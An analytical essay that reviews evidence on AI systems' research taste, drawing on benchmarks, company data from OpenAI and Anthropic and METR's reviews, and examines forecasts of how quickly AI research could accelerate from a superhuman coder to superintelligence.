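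The researchers checked whether their system relied on superficial clues. Its accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead it to choose them. It had a slight bias toward longer descriptions. They also tested it on unpublished projects, to rule out that it already had access to the results. Its accuracy there was 63.6%, well below its 77% on published pairs, though the unpublished set contained only 35 ideas.

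Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering failed, leaving its accuracy at about 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's own explanations were too poor to learn from. The successful version learned which ideas tend to win without learning to explain why. A company could use it to rank ideas, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it can interpret a failed experiment, which requires working out whether the idea was bad, the code was wrong or the test was too small.

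Later work has repeated the main result with different data. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses public leaderboards to determine which of two ideas did better. Small models trained on these comparisons matched or beat much larger general models at predicting the better idea. The comparisons cover only language processing, and the researchers haven't yet shown how much the predictions would help someone choose ideas to pursue.

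### Choosing the next experiment

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), researchers from Amazon and several universities collected more than 2,600 records of AI experiments from nine research settings and had language models rank possible changes by how well they would work. Giving a model lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between its ranking and the true one by 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

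They also had AI agents do several rounds of research, with a limit on how many changes the agents could test. With the lessons, the agents' best improvement was 15.8% larger. For example, if agents without the lessons raised a score by 20 points, agents with them would raise it by about 23. Lessons from other settings made the best improvement 11.6% larger.

The researchers compared 13 language models and found that adding this knowledge could improve the rankings more than switching models or letting a model reason for longer. Wen and colleagues also found that their model needed past results more than a better way of thinking. In both cases the AI lacked practice, which a company with a large archive of its own experiments can supply. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave only a 25% chance that new training environments that use no more compute than the coder's would be enough to reach an SAR. These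 results make that seem somewhat more likely, at least for the part of the job that involves ranking small experiments.

The experiments were small, though. The archive represents about 171,000 H100 chip-hours of computing, an average of about 66 per record, or less than three days on one chip. A leading company's important experiments may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and nobody knows whether lessons from the small experiments carry over to them.

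In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project reported a preliminary finding by P-Zero Research that Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. He gave no scores and didn't describe the experts. If they guessed no better than the experts in the 2025 study, matching them would be weak evidence of good research taste. Still, the evaluation persuaded Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

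If P-Zero's finding holds up, AI's research taste is better than at least one forecaster expected at this stage. Kokotajlo had guessed that AI would have about a median researcher's taste by the time it made coding ten times faster. When Halstead reported the result, Kokotajlo estimated that AI had made coding only twice as fast. AI's taste may therefore have reached expert level on short, checkable questions well before AI could replace a company's programmers.

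Halstead also reasoned that if human-level research taste is closer than the forecasters had thought, human-level coding is probably closer too. The result would then imply earlier dates for both the automated coder (AC) and the SAR, and the gap between them might change little.

### Questions without a known answer

Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE to test how well models judge which research project to start, because a poor initial direction can waste a lot of time. Most of these choices have no answer that anyone can look up. In the benchmark, a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and must pick the one that experienced researchers preferred.

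TASTE scores a model by how often it agrees with researchers, so it can show that an AI has ordinary professional judgment. It can't show that an AI has better judgment than the researchers, which the later milestones require. If the researchers are right about 80% of the pairs, a model that judged every pair correctly would score only 80%, while one that perfectly imitated the researchers, mistakes included, would score 100%.

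Keeping only pairs on which researchers agreed makes the answers more trustworthy, but it leaves out the contested proposals, where good taste probably matters most. An AI wrote the proposals, and one reader estimated that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each. That is much less time than a research team would spend arguing about its next big project.

*TastyBench* uses citations instead of human judges. It ranks papers by how fast they gain citations, measured as the slope of a straight line fitted to each paper's running total. The assumption is that researchers cite work that helped them make progress. But they also cite papers because the topic is fashionable or because everyone uses the same dataset, and an AI company's most valuable discoveries may never be made public.

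### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has data on real research work because its researchers hand so much of it to AI. In the fall of 2025, the company set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, announced that the company had met the goal and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

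OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher is meant to work on AI and its alignment under human supervision. Neither matches a milestone in the forecasts, since the intern doesn't have to replace the coding staff and the researcher doesn't have to equal the best human. The 18 months between the two dates suggest that OpenAI expects it to take a while to get from carrying out research tasks to doing more of a researcher's job, but the dates are targets, which companies often choose for reasons other than what they expect to happen.

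OpenAI measured how often its agents succeed by having an AI system review their work sessions and judge whether they had completed the task. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Its September analysis counted only tasks whose outcome could be established, which favors work that can be checked. If a researcher asks an agent which of three projects looks most promising, it may be years before anyone knows whether the answer was good, so the session is likely to be excluded.

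OpenAI updated its method for *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March.

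OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. People tend to delegate work they expect an agent to manage, which makes the success rates higher than they would be on a random sample of research. But as researchers come to trust the agents, they may hand over harder tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

The agents also need a lot of guidance. In the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. To measure research taste, we would need to know whether a researcher corrected a misunderstanding in ten seconds or supplied the crucial idea, but the figures don't distinguish between the two.

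### An uneven record across coding and judgment

Between August and mid-October, agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving finished models. These results don't fit a simple division in which AI is good at coding and bad at judgment.

Monitoring a training run takes some interpretation, because someone has to notice that a curve looks wrong and decide whether it matters. Writing serving code is programming, but the code has to be extremely fast and reliable, often on specialized hardware, so the 25% figure may reflect a very high standard more than a lack of basic skill. The monitoring figure may overstate ability, because if most runs have nothing wrong with them, an agent that usually reports no problem will usually be right. The two groups of tasks may also differ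 in length.

Even with these qualifications, the results are evidence against treating coding as a single skill that AI will finish learning before it starts on research. If serving code remains too hard for AI for another year or two while AI improves at ranking experiments and interpreting training runs, the AC and SAR could arrive close together.

People still seem to decide what to work on, however. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Output in every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the text that agents produced. That share probably understates the agents' influence, because a recommendation to drop a project can take one sentence, while the code for a project can take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also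 said that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, notes another mismatch in the November figures. Code per contributor had risen about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had nearly stopped growing. One explanation is that the researchers can't come up with worthwhile experiments any faster, so more code doesn't help. Another is that they have run out of compute to test their ideas. OpenAI had warned that compute might become a larger constraint. Only the first explanation would be evidence about research taste, and the totals are consistent with both.

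In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts exaggerate how much AI can do on its own. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths estimated from METR's time horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents actually manage and 41 times as long as those Google's agents manage. For *AI 2027*, the ratio is more than 110 at both companies. He also finds that the gap with OpenAI's data grew between June and October.

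Part of the difference comes from what counts as success. Unlike METR's tidy tasks, a request from an OpenAI researcher may leave out much of what the agent needs to know, and the researcher then corrects the agent along the way. Real work is like this too, so Naam's comparison is a fair warning against reading a time horizon as the length of project an AI can take over. The comparison matters less for the order of the milestones. Much of what OpenAI's researchers delegate is programming, so poor results on real tasks delay the AC as well as the SAR.

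OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. The AC definition involves a similar trade, but the company gives up all its programmers. The researchers' answers were hypothetical. They also cover everything the agents do, so they don't measure coding and taste separately.

### Anthropic's staff and its outside reviewers

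Anthropic has relied on its employees' opinions to judge how close its models are to automating research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed this part of the company's February Risk Report, which included a survey of how staff used its models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and cited its earlier research on how unreliable such answers are.

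The other evidence was difficult for outsiders to assess. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report depended substantially on internal research tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress, and Anthropic had published neither. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A survey question about whether a model can replace a researcher has the same weakness, because everyone could truthfully answer no even if the model did most of the researcher's work.

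METR later got much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

A companion study estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the study found that improvement on well-defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as before, though it is unclear how well this applies to more complex work. The faster pace could come from better research choices, or from people making the same choices and getting the code back sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) might have helped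 to distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic's system cards, which describe its models' abilities and risks, have a similar limitation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This figure measures the pace of progress, so it doesn't show which parts of the research the model improved.

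According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic's essay "When AI builds itself" says that Claude matches or outperforms people at writing code and running experiments, and that choosing what to investigate is the one thing that still clearly belongs to humans. This division of labor is what the forecasters would expect. As the post's title indicates, its writer doesn't expect it to last.

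Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data to estimate when Claude will lead the company's research. Mowshowitz quotes his estimate, which has Claude leading by mid-2027 and plausibly coming close to fully automating the research by the end of that year. The assumption with the least evidence is that a trend from the period when people chose the research direction will continue once AI chooses it.

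### How long the gap could be

For short research questions with checkable answers, the evidence suggests that AI will match experts by the time it automates coding or soon after. A 2025 model needed only a few thousand past results to predict outcomes better than a panel of experts, and a 2026 model may match experts without any special preparation. If choosing experiments only required answering such questions, AI might already have the necessary judgment by the time it fully automated coding.

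Setting a research direction for several months is a different task from picking the better of two ideas, which doesn't help much if both address the wrong problem. A research leader has to decide which problem to work on, when to give up on an approach that keeps failing, and whether a surprising result justifies abandoning the original plan. None of the published tests measures how well AI makes these decisions over the time it takes to see their results.

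People still make these decisions, but that is weak evidence that AI can't. Companies have reasons, including safety, to leave them to people, and OpenAI lists whether to scale, pause or deploy a system among the things people decide. Greenblatt's open-ended project is better evidence of a weakness, because the AI was free to choose what to try and chose badly, though he used models from early 2026.

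A gap of a year or two therefore seems more likely than one of five or ten, but the tests can't rule out the longer one. If long-term direction is the last research skill that AI learns, AI could reach the maximum score on every existing benchmark years before the SAR arrives. Kinniment and colleagues already find that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

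## Whether AI research speeds itself up enough to keep the gaps short

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, human researchers working without AI would need about 4 years to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 19 more to reach a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and another 95 to reach superintelligence (ASI). The forecast compresses these 118 years into about one, so the short gaps depend almost entirely on how much AI speeds up AI research.

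### From human years to calendar time

The forecasters convert the human-only years into calendar time by dividing them by the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means one week of research with AI produces as much progress as five weeks without it.

AI improves during each gap, so the multiplier grows. The forecasters choose a value for each milestone and assume exponential growth in between. In a gap that starts at 5 and ends at 25, for example, the multiplier is about 11 when half the work is done. If H is the number of human-only years, a is the multiplier at the start and b is the multiplier at the end, the calendar time in years is

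H(1 − a/b) / (a ln(b/a))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the first gap, H/a is 4/5, or 0.8 years, which is how long the gap would last if the multiplier stayed at 5. Its growth to 25 cuts the time in half, to about 0.4 years.

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Years if the multiplier stays at its starting value | Years if it grows | FutureSearch's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
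| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.76 | 0.3 | 1 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.16 | — |

The published median for the first gap is 0.3 years, a little less than the formula gives, because in 15% of the simulations the first SC is already an SAR and the gap is zero. The overall median therefore falls at about the 41st percentile of the remaining simulations, where H is about 3.4 years and the formula gives 0.34 years.

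If the multipliers were smaller, with the coder only doubling the pace of research and the AI researcher making it five times faster, the same 4 years of work would take 1.3 years instead of about 5 months. But a starting multiplier of 2 may be too low. In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR found that improvement on well-defined tasks was already running at roughly twice the earlier pace, before any company was known to have automated its coding.

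The later gaps depend even more on the multiplier continuing to grow. If it stopped at 25, the step from SAR to SIAR would take nine months and the step from SIAR to ASI nearly four years. The last gap is the shortest in the forecast only because AI is expected to be making research hundreds of times faster by then.

FutureSearch's forecasters were more cautious. Three of them estimated the second gap, assuming an SAR in 2027, and their combined median was one year. They thought people would need less time for this step without AI's help than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, 11.5 years against 19, so they must have expected AI to speed up the work much less. Dividing the median time without AI by the median gap gives a rough average speed-up of 12 times for FutureSearch and 60 times for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

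The simulations also treat the multipliers as known exactly, so all the spread in the results comes from uncertainty about the human-only years. Even so, the 80% range for the second gap runs from two weeks to 56 years.

### Where the multipliers come from

The coder's multiplier of 5 is a guess built out of smaller guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes the writing of code about 100 times faster. Research as a whole speeds up much less, because people still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to do next. The forecasters therefore listed ways a company could use almost unlimited coding labor to get more out of its chips:

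| Effect | Guessed speed-up |
|---|---|
| Giving the most important project most of the chips for a while | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Catching bugs and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

The first and least obvious effect is that faster coding lets a team make better use of extra chips. Suppose a team has a fifth of the company's chips. Giving the team all the chips today would make it perhaps 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote its next experiment. If writing code took almost no time, the team could start each run as soon as the last one finished, and having all the chips might make it nearly five times faster.

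Multiplying the effects gives about 5.8, which the forecasters rounded down to 5. The same approach gave 417 for the SAR, which they rejected as too high. They acknowledge that this casts some doubt on the 5 as well. They used surveys for the SAR instead, but had no comparable survey for the coder.

The forecasters' preferred figure for the SAR, 25, comes from two calculations. One assumes that every researcher at the company works 30 times faster with the same chips, so each has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. The forecasters lowered this to 40%, since research at the leading companies uses more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. (Their formula actually gives 26%, so their figure is slightly too cautious.)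 Multiplying 30 by 22% gives an overall speedup of about 7.

They then multiplied by 3 because there would also be 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 because all of them would be as good as the best. Finally, they roughly halved the result, to 26, because near-identical copies would miss the same things.

In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times more compute would make research between 1.2 and 2 times faster. That suggests compute doesn't limit research very tightly, but many respondents probably don't do the kind of research where compute is a tight constraint.

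The other calculation uses a March 2024 survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They estimated how much faster AI progress would be with 30 AI copies of each colleague, each working 30 times faster. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this, because software accounts for only about half of AI progress, and multiplied by 2.5 for talent, which gives about 24. The same five people also estimated the individual sources of speed-up. Multiplied together, these estimates gave an average of 14, almost three times the direct estimate.

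The forecasters were surprised by how closely the two results agreed, but the calculations aren't fully independent because both use the factor of 2.5. That factor comes from a survey in which eight of the forecasters' friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25. Because a real company already has some of its best people, the forecasters counted half of this gap on a logarithmic scale, taking the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5.

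The median answer in that survey was 3.25 for experiment selection alone. An SIAR is by definition two such steps above the best researcher, and 3.25 squared is roughly 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. If the eight friends' median answer had been 2, the multiplier would rise only to 100. The step from SAR to SIAR would then take five months instead of three and a half, so this answer has only a modest effect on the gap. The ASI's multiplier of 2,000 extrapolates further, with some allowance for diminishing returns.

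### Where the human-only years come from

On AXRP, Lifland said the estimates of human-only years were probably the method's biggest weakness. Researchers can at least imagine having a tenth of the compute, but it's much harder for them to say how long humans on their own would take to turn an AI as good as the best human researcher into one that is far better.

The 4 years for the first gap come from a judgment about what a superhuman coder would lack. The forecasters derived the 19 years for the second from a rule about diminishing returns, under which each equal step in ability multiplies the total research required by the same factor. They assume about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, before AI matches a median researcher at the company, and 5 more before it becomes an SAR, so the total grows by a factor of 1.5. The second gap is twice as large a step in ability, so the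 total has to grow by that factor twice, from 15 years' worth to about 34, an increase of 19.

This result is very sensitive to the assumption that getting from the median researcher to the SAR takes 5 years. If it took 10, total research would double from 10 years to 20, and would then have to double twice more, to 80. The second gap would therefore need 60 human-only years of research and would last eleven months instead of three and a half.

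The 95-year estimate for the last gap comes from extending the same rule by another one and a half steps of that size, partly on the assumption that skill at AI research carries over to other fields. The 80% range runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the top end is probably too high, but note that software progress on a fixed set of chips could conceivably slow down that much.

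### Slow steps in the research

The forecasters have several times heard an objection based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If researchers spend 10% of their time on something AI can't speed up, then research can't go more than 10 times faster, even if everything else becomes instant. Multipliers of 25 or 2,000 would therefore be impossible.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law assumes the company keeps doing the same research, only faster. Suppose coding takes half of the researchers' time and an AI can't write code. If the AI picks experiments that teach them three times as much, progress triples even though coding takes as long as before.

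The reply is sound, but it applies only when the AI's research taste is better than people's. Until then, Amdahl's law applies to a company with superb coding and ordinary judgment. Lifland recalled on AXRP that in the newer AI Futures Model, unlimited coding labor alone makes research only about 15 times faster. After that, more code doesn't help, because the company has limited compute and no better idea of how to use it. The objection is therefore strongest for the gap between the coder and the AI researcher.

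The slow steps may also shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two effects of better technology: AI gets more done per chip on the tasks it can already do, and the share of tasks that only people can do gets smaller. Because the tasks depend on each other, greater efficiency on the automated tasks can't fully make up for a shortage of people to do the rest.

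The later gaps depend on how far an AI's research taste can surpass that of people. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it could be worth at least 1,000 times as much as the best human's. They point out that the best researchers seem to be well ahead of the very good ones, with no sign of a ceiling, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the best person alive were close to the limit. These arguments make some further improvement likely, but they are weak evidence of how much. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare themselves to a caveman who has waded into the sea and is trying to guess its depth miles from shore.

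### Scarce compute for experiments

Aschenbrenner considers compute probably the most important bottleneck. His answer in Situational Awareness is that AI researchers won't have more chips but should be able to use them at least ten times better. He gives several reasons:

- Much research works at small scale. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took eight chips a few days to train. By his projection, a company's main cluster could train 100,000 models the size of GPT-4 in a year.
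- Careful preparation saves compute. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding silly bugs and running only the most informative experiments would save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects.
- Experience can replace experiments. An intern at a leading company told him that she or he kept proposing experiments, only for a senior researcher to predict the result without running them. AI could train on millions of past results and develop much better intuitions.
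- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so early gains pay for more research.

His friend James Bradbury offered a counterexample. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, compared with perhaps a thousand people doing this research at the leading companies, yet the companies make most of the important progress. Bradbury thinks this is because academics don't have enough compute. If so, adding millions of AI researchers without adding chips might not achieve much.

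Aschenbrenner answers that few academics worked on language models until recently, that they don't know the companies' unpublished methods, and that the strong ones number only in the thousands. These are good reasons not to treat academia as a clean test, but they don't show that compute was unimportant. Academics may have avoided large language models partly because they couldn't afford to train them.

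In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labor can replace compute, using the elasticity of substitution between them (σ). If σ is above 1, a company can make up for scarce compute with more research labor. If it is below 1, adding labor eventually helps very little unless compute grows too.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, progress can feed on itself if σ is above 1 and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, it can do so only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that even a fixed human staff would keep accelerating. They find that fairly implausible, so in their view the outcome depends almost entirely on σ.

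One estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute and research labor can substitute for each other, uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes. Based on 27 data points, one for each company and year, the estimate was 2.58. That would mean that when salaries rise 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by about 2.6%.

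But models also grew much larger, and so did the experiments needed to improve them. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many nearly full-size experiments a company could run, instead of measuring its total compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

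Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu didn't have figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year, which may largely explain the second result. The first estimate uses total compute, but if that were the right measure, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed it completely.

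Their analysis is more useful for showing that the dispute is about how large experiments need to be. If small experiments are enough, AI labor can make a lot of progress on existing chips. If AI has to test its ideas at nearly full size, Aschenbrenner's point about experiments needing less compute is much weaker, because companies also use better algorithms to build better full-size models, and the number of full-size experiments they can run stays the same. Getting better at predicting large results from small ones would help. Aschenbrenner expects AI to become very good at this, for example by judging a large run after its first 1%. Existing tests of research prediction use small experiments, so they don't settle whether it will.

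Scarce compute could also limit the speed-up without preventing it. Suppose Aschenbrenner is right about the factor of ten, but it never rises above that. Kokotajlo and Lifland's human-only years would then put the SAR about five months after the coder, the SIAR almost two years after the SAR, and ASI nearly ten years after the SIAR. A compute bottleneck like this would lengthen the later gaps far more than the first.

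### Whether new ideas run out too quickly

A better AI does more research, but it also faces harder problems because of diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the relative strength of these two effects determines whether there is a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress that comes from AI improving AI software, without additional chips.

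Aschenbrenner roughly estimates whether better algorithms add research labor faster than further improvements require it. Algorithms had been getting about 100 times more efficient every four years, while the research staff of a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold gain in efficiency provides 100 times as much AI research labor, and the next hundredfold gain needs only ten times as much, progress accelerates.

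Compute for experiments also grew over those four years, but the estimate attributes all the progress to the researchers, so it probably exaggerates what they could do with a fixed number of chips. His second argument, which avoids this problem, is that the jump from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of 100 million is so large that it could bring several orders of magnitude of progress even if the process then slowed down.

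Forecasters often use a number called r to describe how strongly AI research speeds itself up. It is roughly how many times AI's research ability doubles each time the total amount of research doubles, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Tom Davidson, whose models of takeoff influenced most of the later ones, put r at 2 in 2022 and later lowered his estimate to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures for the step up to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) imply about 4. The AI Futures Project later calculated that the rest of their model had used 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another.

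Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Davidson mainly looks at efficiency, such as how much less compute a 2025 algorithm needs to match an AI from 2015. Kokotajlo and Lifland would measure how much *more* compute the 2015 algorithm would need to match an AI from 2025. That number could be enormous, or infinite if the old algorithm could never match the newer AI. They argue that Magnus Carlsen wouldn't catch up with the best chess programs even if he studied for a billion years. Davidson doubles r to allow for this, but they think that is too little. They may be right, but nobody can easily measure how much compute an old algorithm would need to do something it has never done, so the higher values of r rest mostly on intuition.

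Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, builds a forecast around the lower value. The forecast starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies working 30 times faster, and it holds compute constant. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. The forecast uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, and there is about a 60% chance that progress then accelerates further. Progress eventually slows as software approaches its limits, which Forethought guesses are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

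Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten do. These years count progress from both chips and software, so achieving three of them from software alone requires about six years' worth of software progress. Forethought gives a roughly 20% chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median.

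Comparing this with the milestones requires an estimate of how many years of progress separate them. Forethought uses a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that six years of progress take AI from the level of top experts to about three times the median-to-best gap above them. An SIAR is twice that gap above the best, so it would be about four years of progress away if ability rises steadily. On this estimate, the chance of getting from an SAR to an SIAR within a year is between 20% and 60%, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for that step is under four months.

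The two forecasts aren't entirely independent evidence. Forethought based its initial speed-up partly on the same March 2024 survey of five employees and partly on Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculations. It also assumes that σ is exactly 1, halfway between Whitfill and Wu's two cases. In a model like this, with a lower σ, scarce compute would limit progress more as AI labor grew.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect the explosion to end quickly, with r falling below 1 before software becomes ten times more efficient. This forecast is part of their wider argument that AI's value will come mainly from automating ordinary work.

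### When better research taste is enough

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project stopped estimating human-only years. Its new model simulates how coding, research taste and compute combine to produce progress. More code soon stops helping, so the forecasters think a very fast takeoff would have to come mostly from better taste. They therefore ask whether improvements in taste could keep accelerating on their own.

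Suppose software becomes ten times more efficient. The company can now build AI with better taste, which raises its research effort by a factor of 10^M. But ideas have also become harder to find, so another tenfold gain in efficiency requires the company to multiply its research stock, the total research it has ever done, by 10^β. If M is larger than β, research effort grows faster than the amount required, and each tenfold gain arrives sooner than the last.

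In the model's median case, M was 0.248 and β was 0.315. A tenfold gain in software therefore raised research effort by a factor of 1.77, but the research stock had to grow by a factor of 2.07 for the next tenfold gain, which would take 2.07/1.77, or about 1.17, times as long. The forecasters usually count doublings of AI R&D uplift, their newer name for the progress multiplier. On that measure, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone doesn't produce acceleration.

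In the old model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months in the old model and 13 years in the new one, not counting any help from better coding or more chips.

The uncertainty is large enough to include both outcomes. Taste alone produced acceleration in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% the acceleration was at least as sharp as in the old model. (The model's 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median is a separate figure, since growing compute and better coding can also produce a fast takeoff.)

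The forecasters estimate β from the history of AI software. M combines how much better the top researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, which they estimate mostly from surveys, with how quickly AI moves through that range as it improves. To estimate that speed, they looked at how fast AI had passed through the human range at other skills. Lifland said on AXRP that hardly anyone had publicly studied the speed for research taste, although it is the most important influence on whether takeoff is fast.

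In August 2026, after an early evaluation of research taste, Lifland raised both inputs to M. With the rest of the December model unchanged, his new figures bring M to about 0.29, still slightly below β. Kokotajlo's and Halstead's figures for the same inputs give about 0.38 and 0.36, both above β. The three forecasters disagree about whether taste alone would produce acceleration because they use different values for two inputs that nobody has measured well.

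### What current data suggest

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a similar question about present-day AI. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or chips. For that to happen, AI capabilities have to feed back into research strongly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Shortages of people, data or any kind of compute can weaken that feedback.

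By one estimate, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since the arrival of coding agents, each point has raised productivity by about 9%. Over ten points, gains of 9% compound to a factor of 2.4, compared with a factor of 4 for gains of 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and say the feedback has been getting stronger, so AI might cross the threshold soon. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports have been unreliable before. The figure also describes a period when people still chose which research to do. If better research taste is what eventually drives acceleration, the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 can't show how strong that effect will be.

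The gaps could be short even below the threshold, because the test leaves out the ongoing growth in staff and chips. AI could keep improving quickly and pass several milestones within a few years without ever being able to sustain the acceleration by itself.

### Time to train the next model

A better algorithm doesn't make a company's AI researchers smarter until the company has trained a model with it. Large training runs have taken months. If each run takes three months and has to finish before the next begins, a company can produce only four generations of models in a year, however fast its AI finds improvements.

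The AI Futures Project left this out until August 2026, when it began simulating the leading company's training runs explicitly. The change makes takeoff somewhat slower and makes a very fast one less likely. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead also allows for unforeseen delays by setting a minimum of six months between the automated coder (AC) and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI).

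Companies can shorten training by accepting smaller gains in ability. Aschenbrenner suggests that a company with five orders of magnitude of efficiency gains could use one of them to finish a run in days instead of months. He also expects only a few big runs during the intelligence explosion, each bringing a large jump in ability. If he is right, a company could skip a milestone, because the model after its superhuman coder might already be an SIAR. Forethought tested a version of its model that puts some software progress into faster training, and its overall conclusions stayed the same.

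### How long the whole takeoff might last

| Forecast | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | AI that can do all AI research, to superintelligence | A year, perhaps a few months or a few years |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | SC to ASI | Median of about a year |
| Forethought, August 2025 | First year after AI automates AI research | About 60% chance of at least 3 years' progress, 20% of at least 10 |
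| AI Futures Model with Lifland's settings, December 2025 | AC to ASI | 26% chance of under 1 year, 43% of under 3 |
| Lifland on AXRP, 2026 | AC to ASI | Median of 2 years, with a 20% chance of more than about 10 |

Lifland expects a faster takeoff than his model predicts. In December 2025 he put the chance of a takeoff in under three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%. The model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, which might matter within a year or so. It also assumes that research will keep needing as much compute as it does now, but a company with plenty of AI labor could turn to projects that need less compute.

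Subtracting one median date from another makes these gaps look longer than the forecasters think they are. Lifland's median dates for AC and TED-AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. The time to AC and the time from AC to TED-AI both have a long tail of slow outcomes, so the median of the total is well above the two medians added together.

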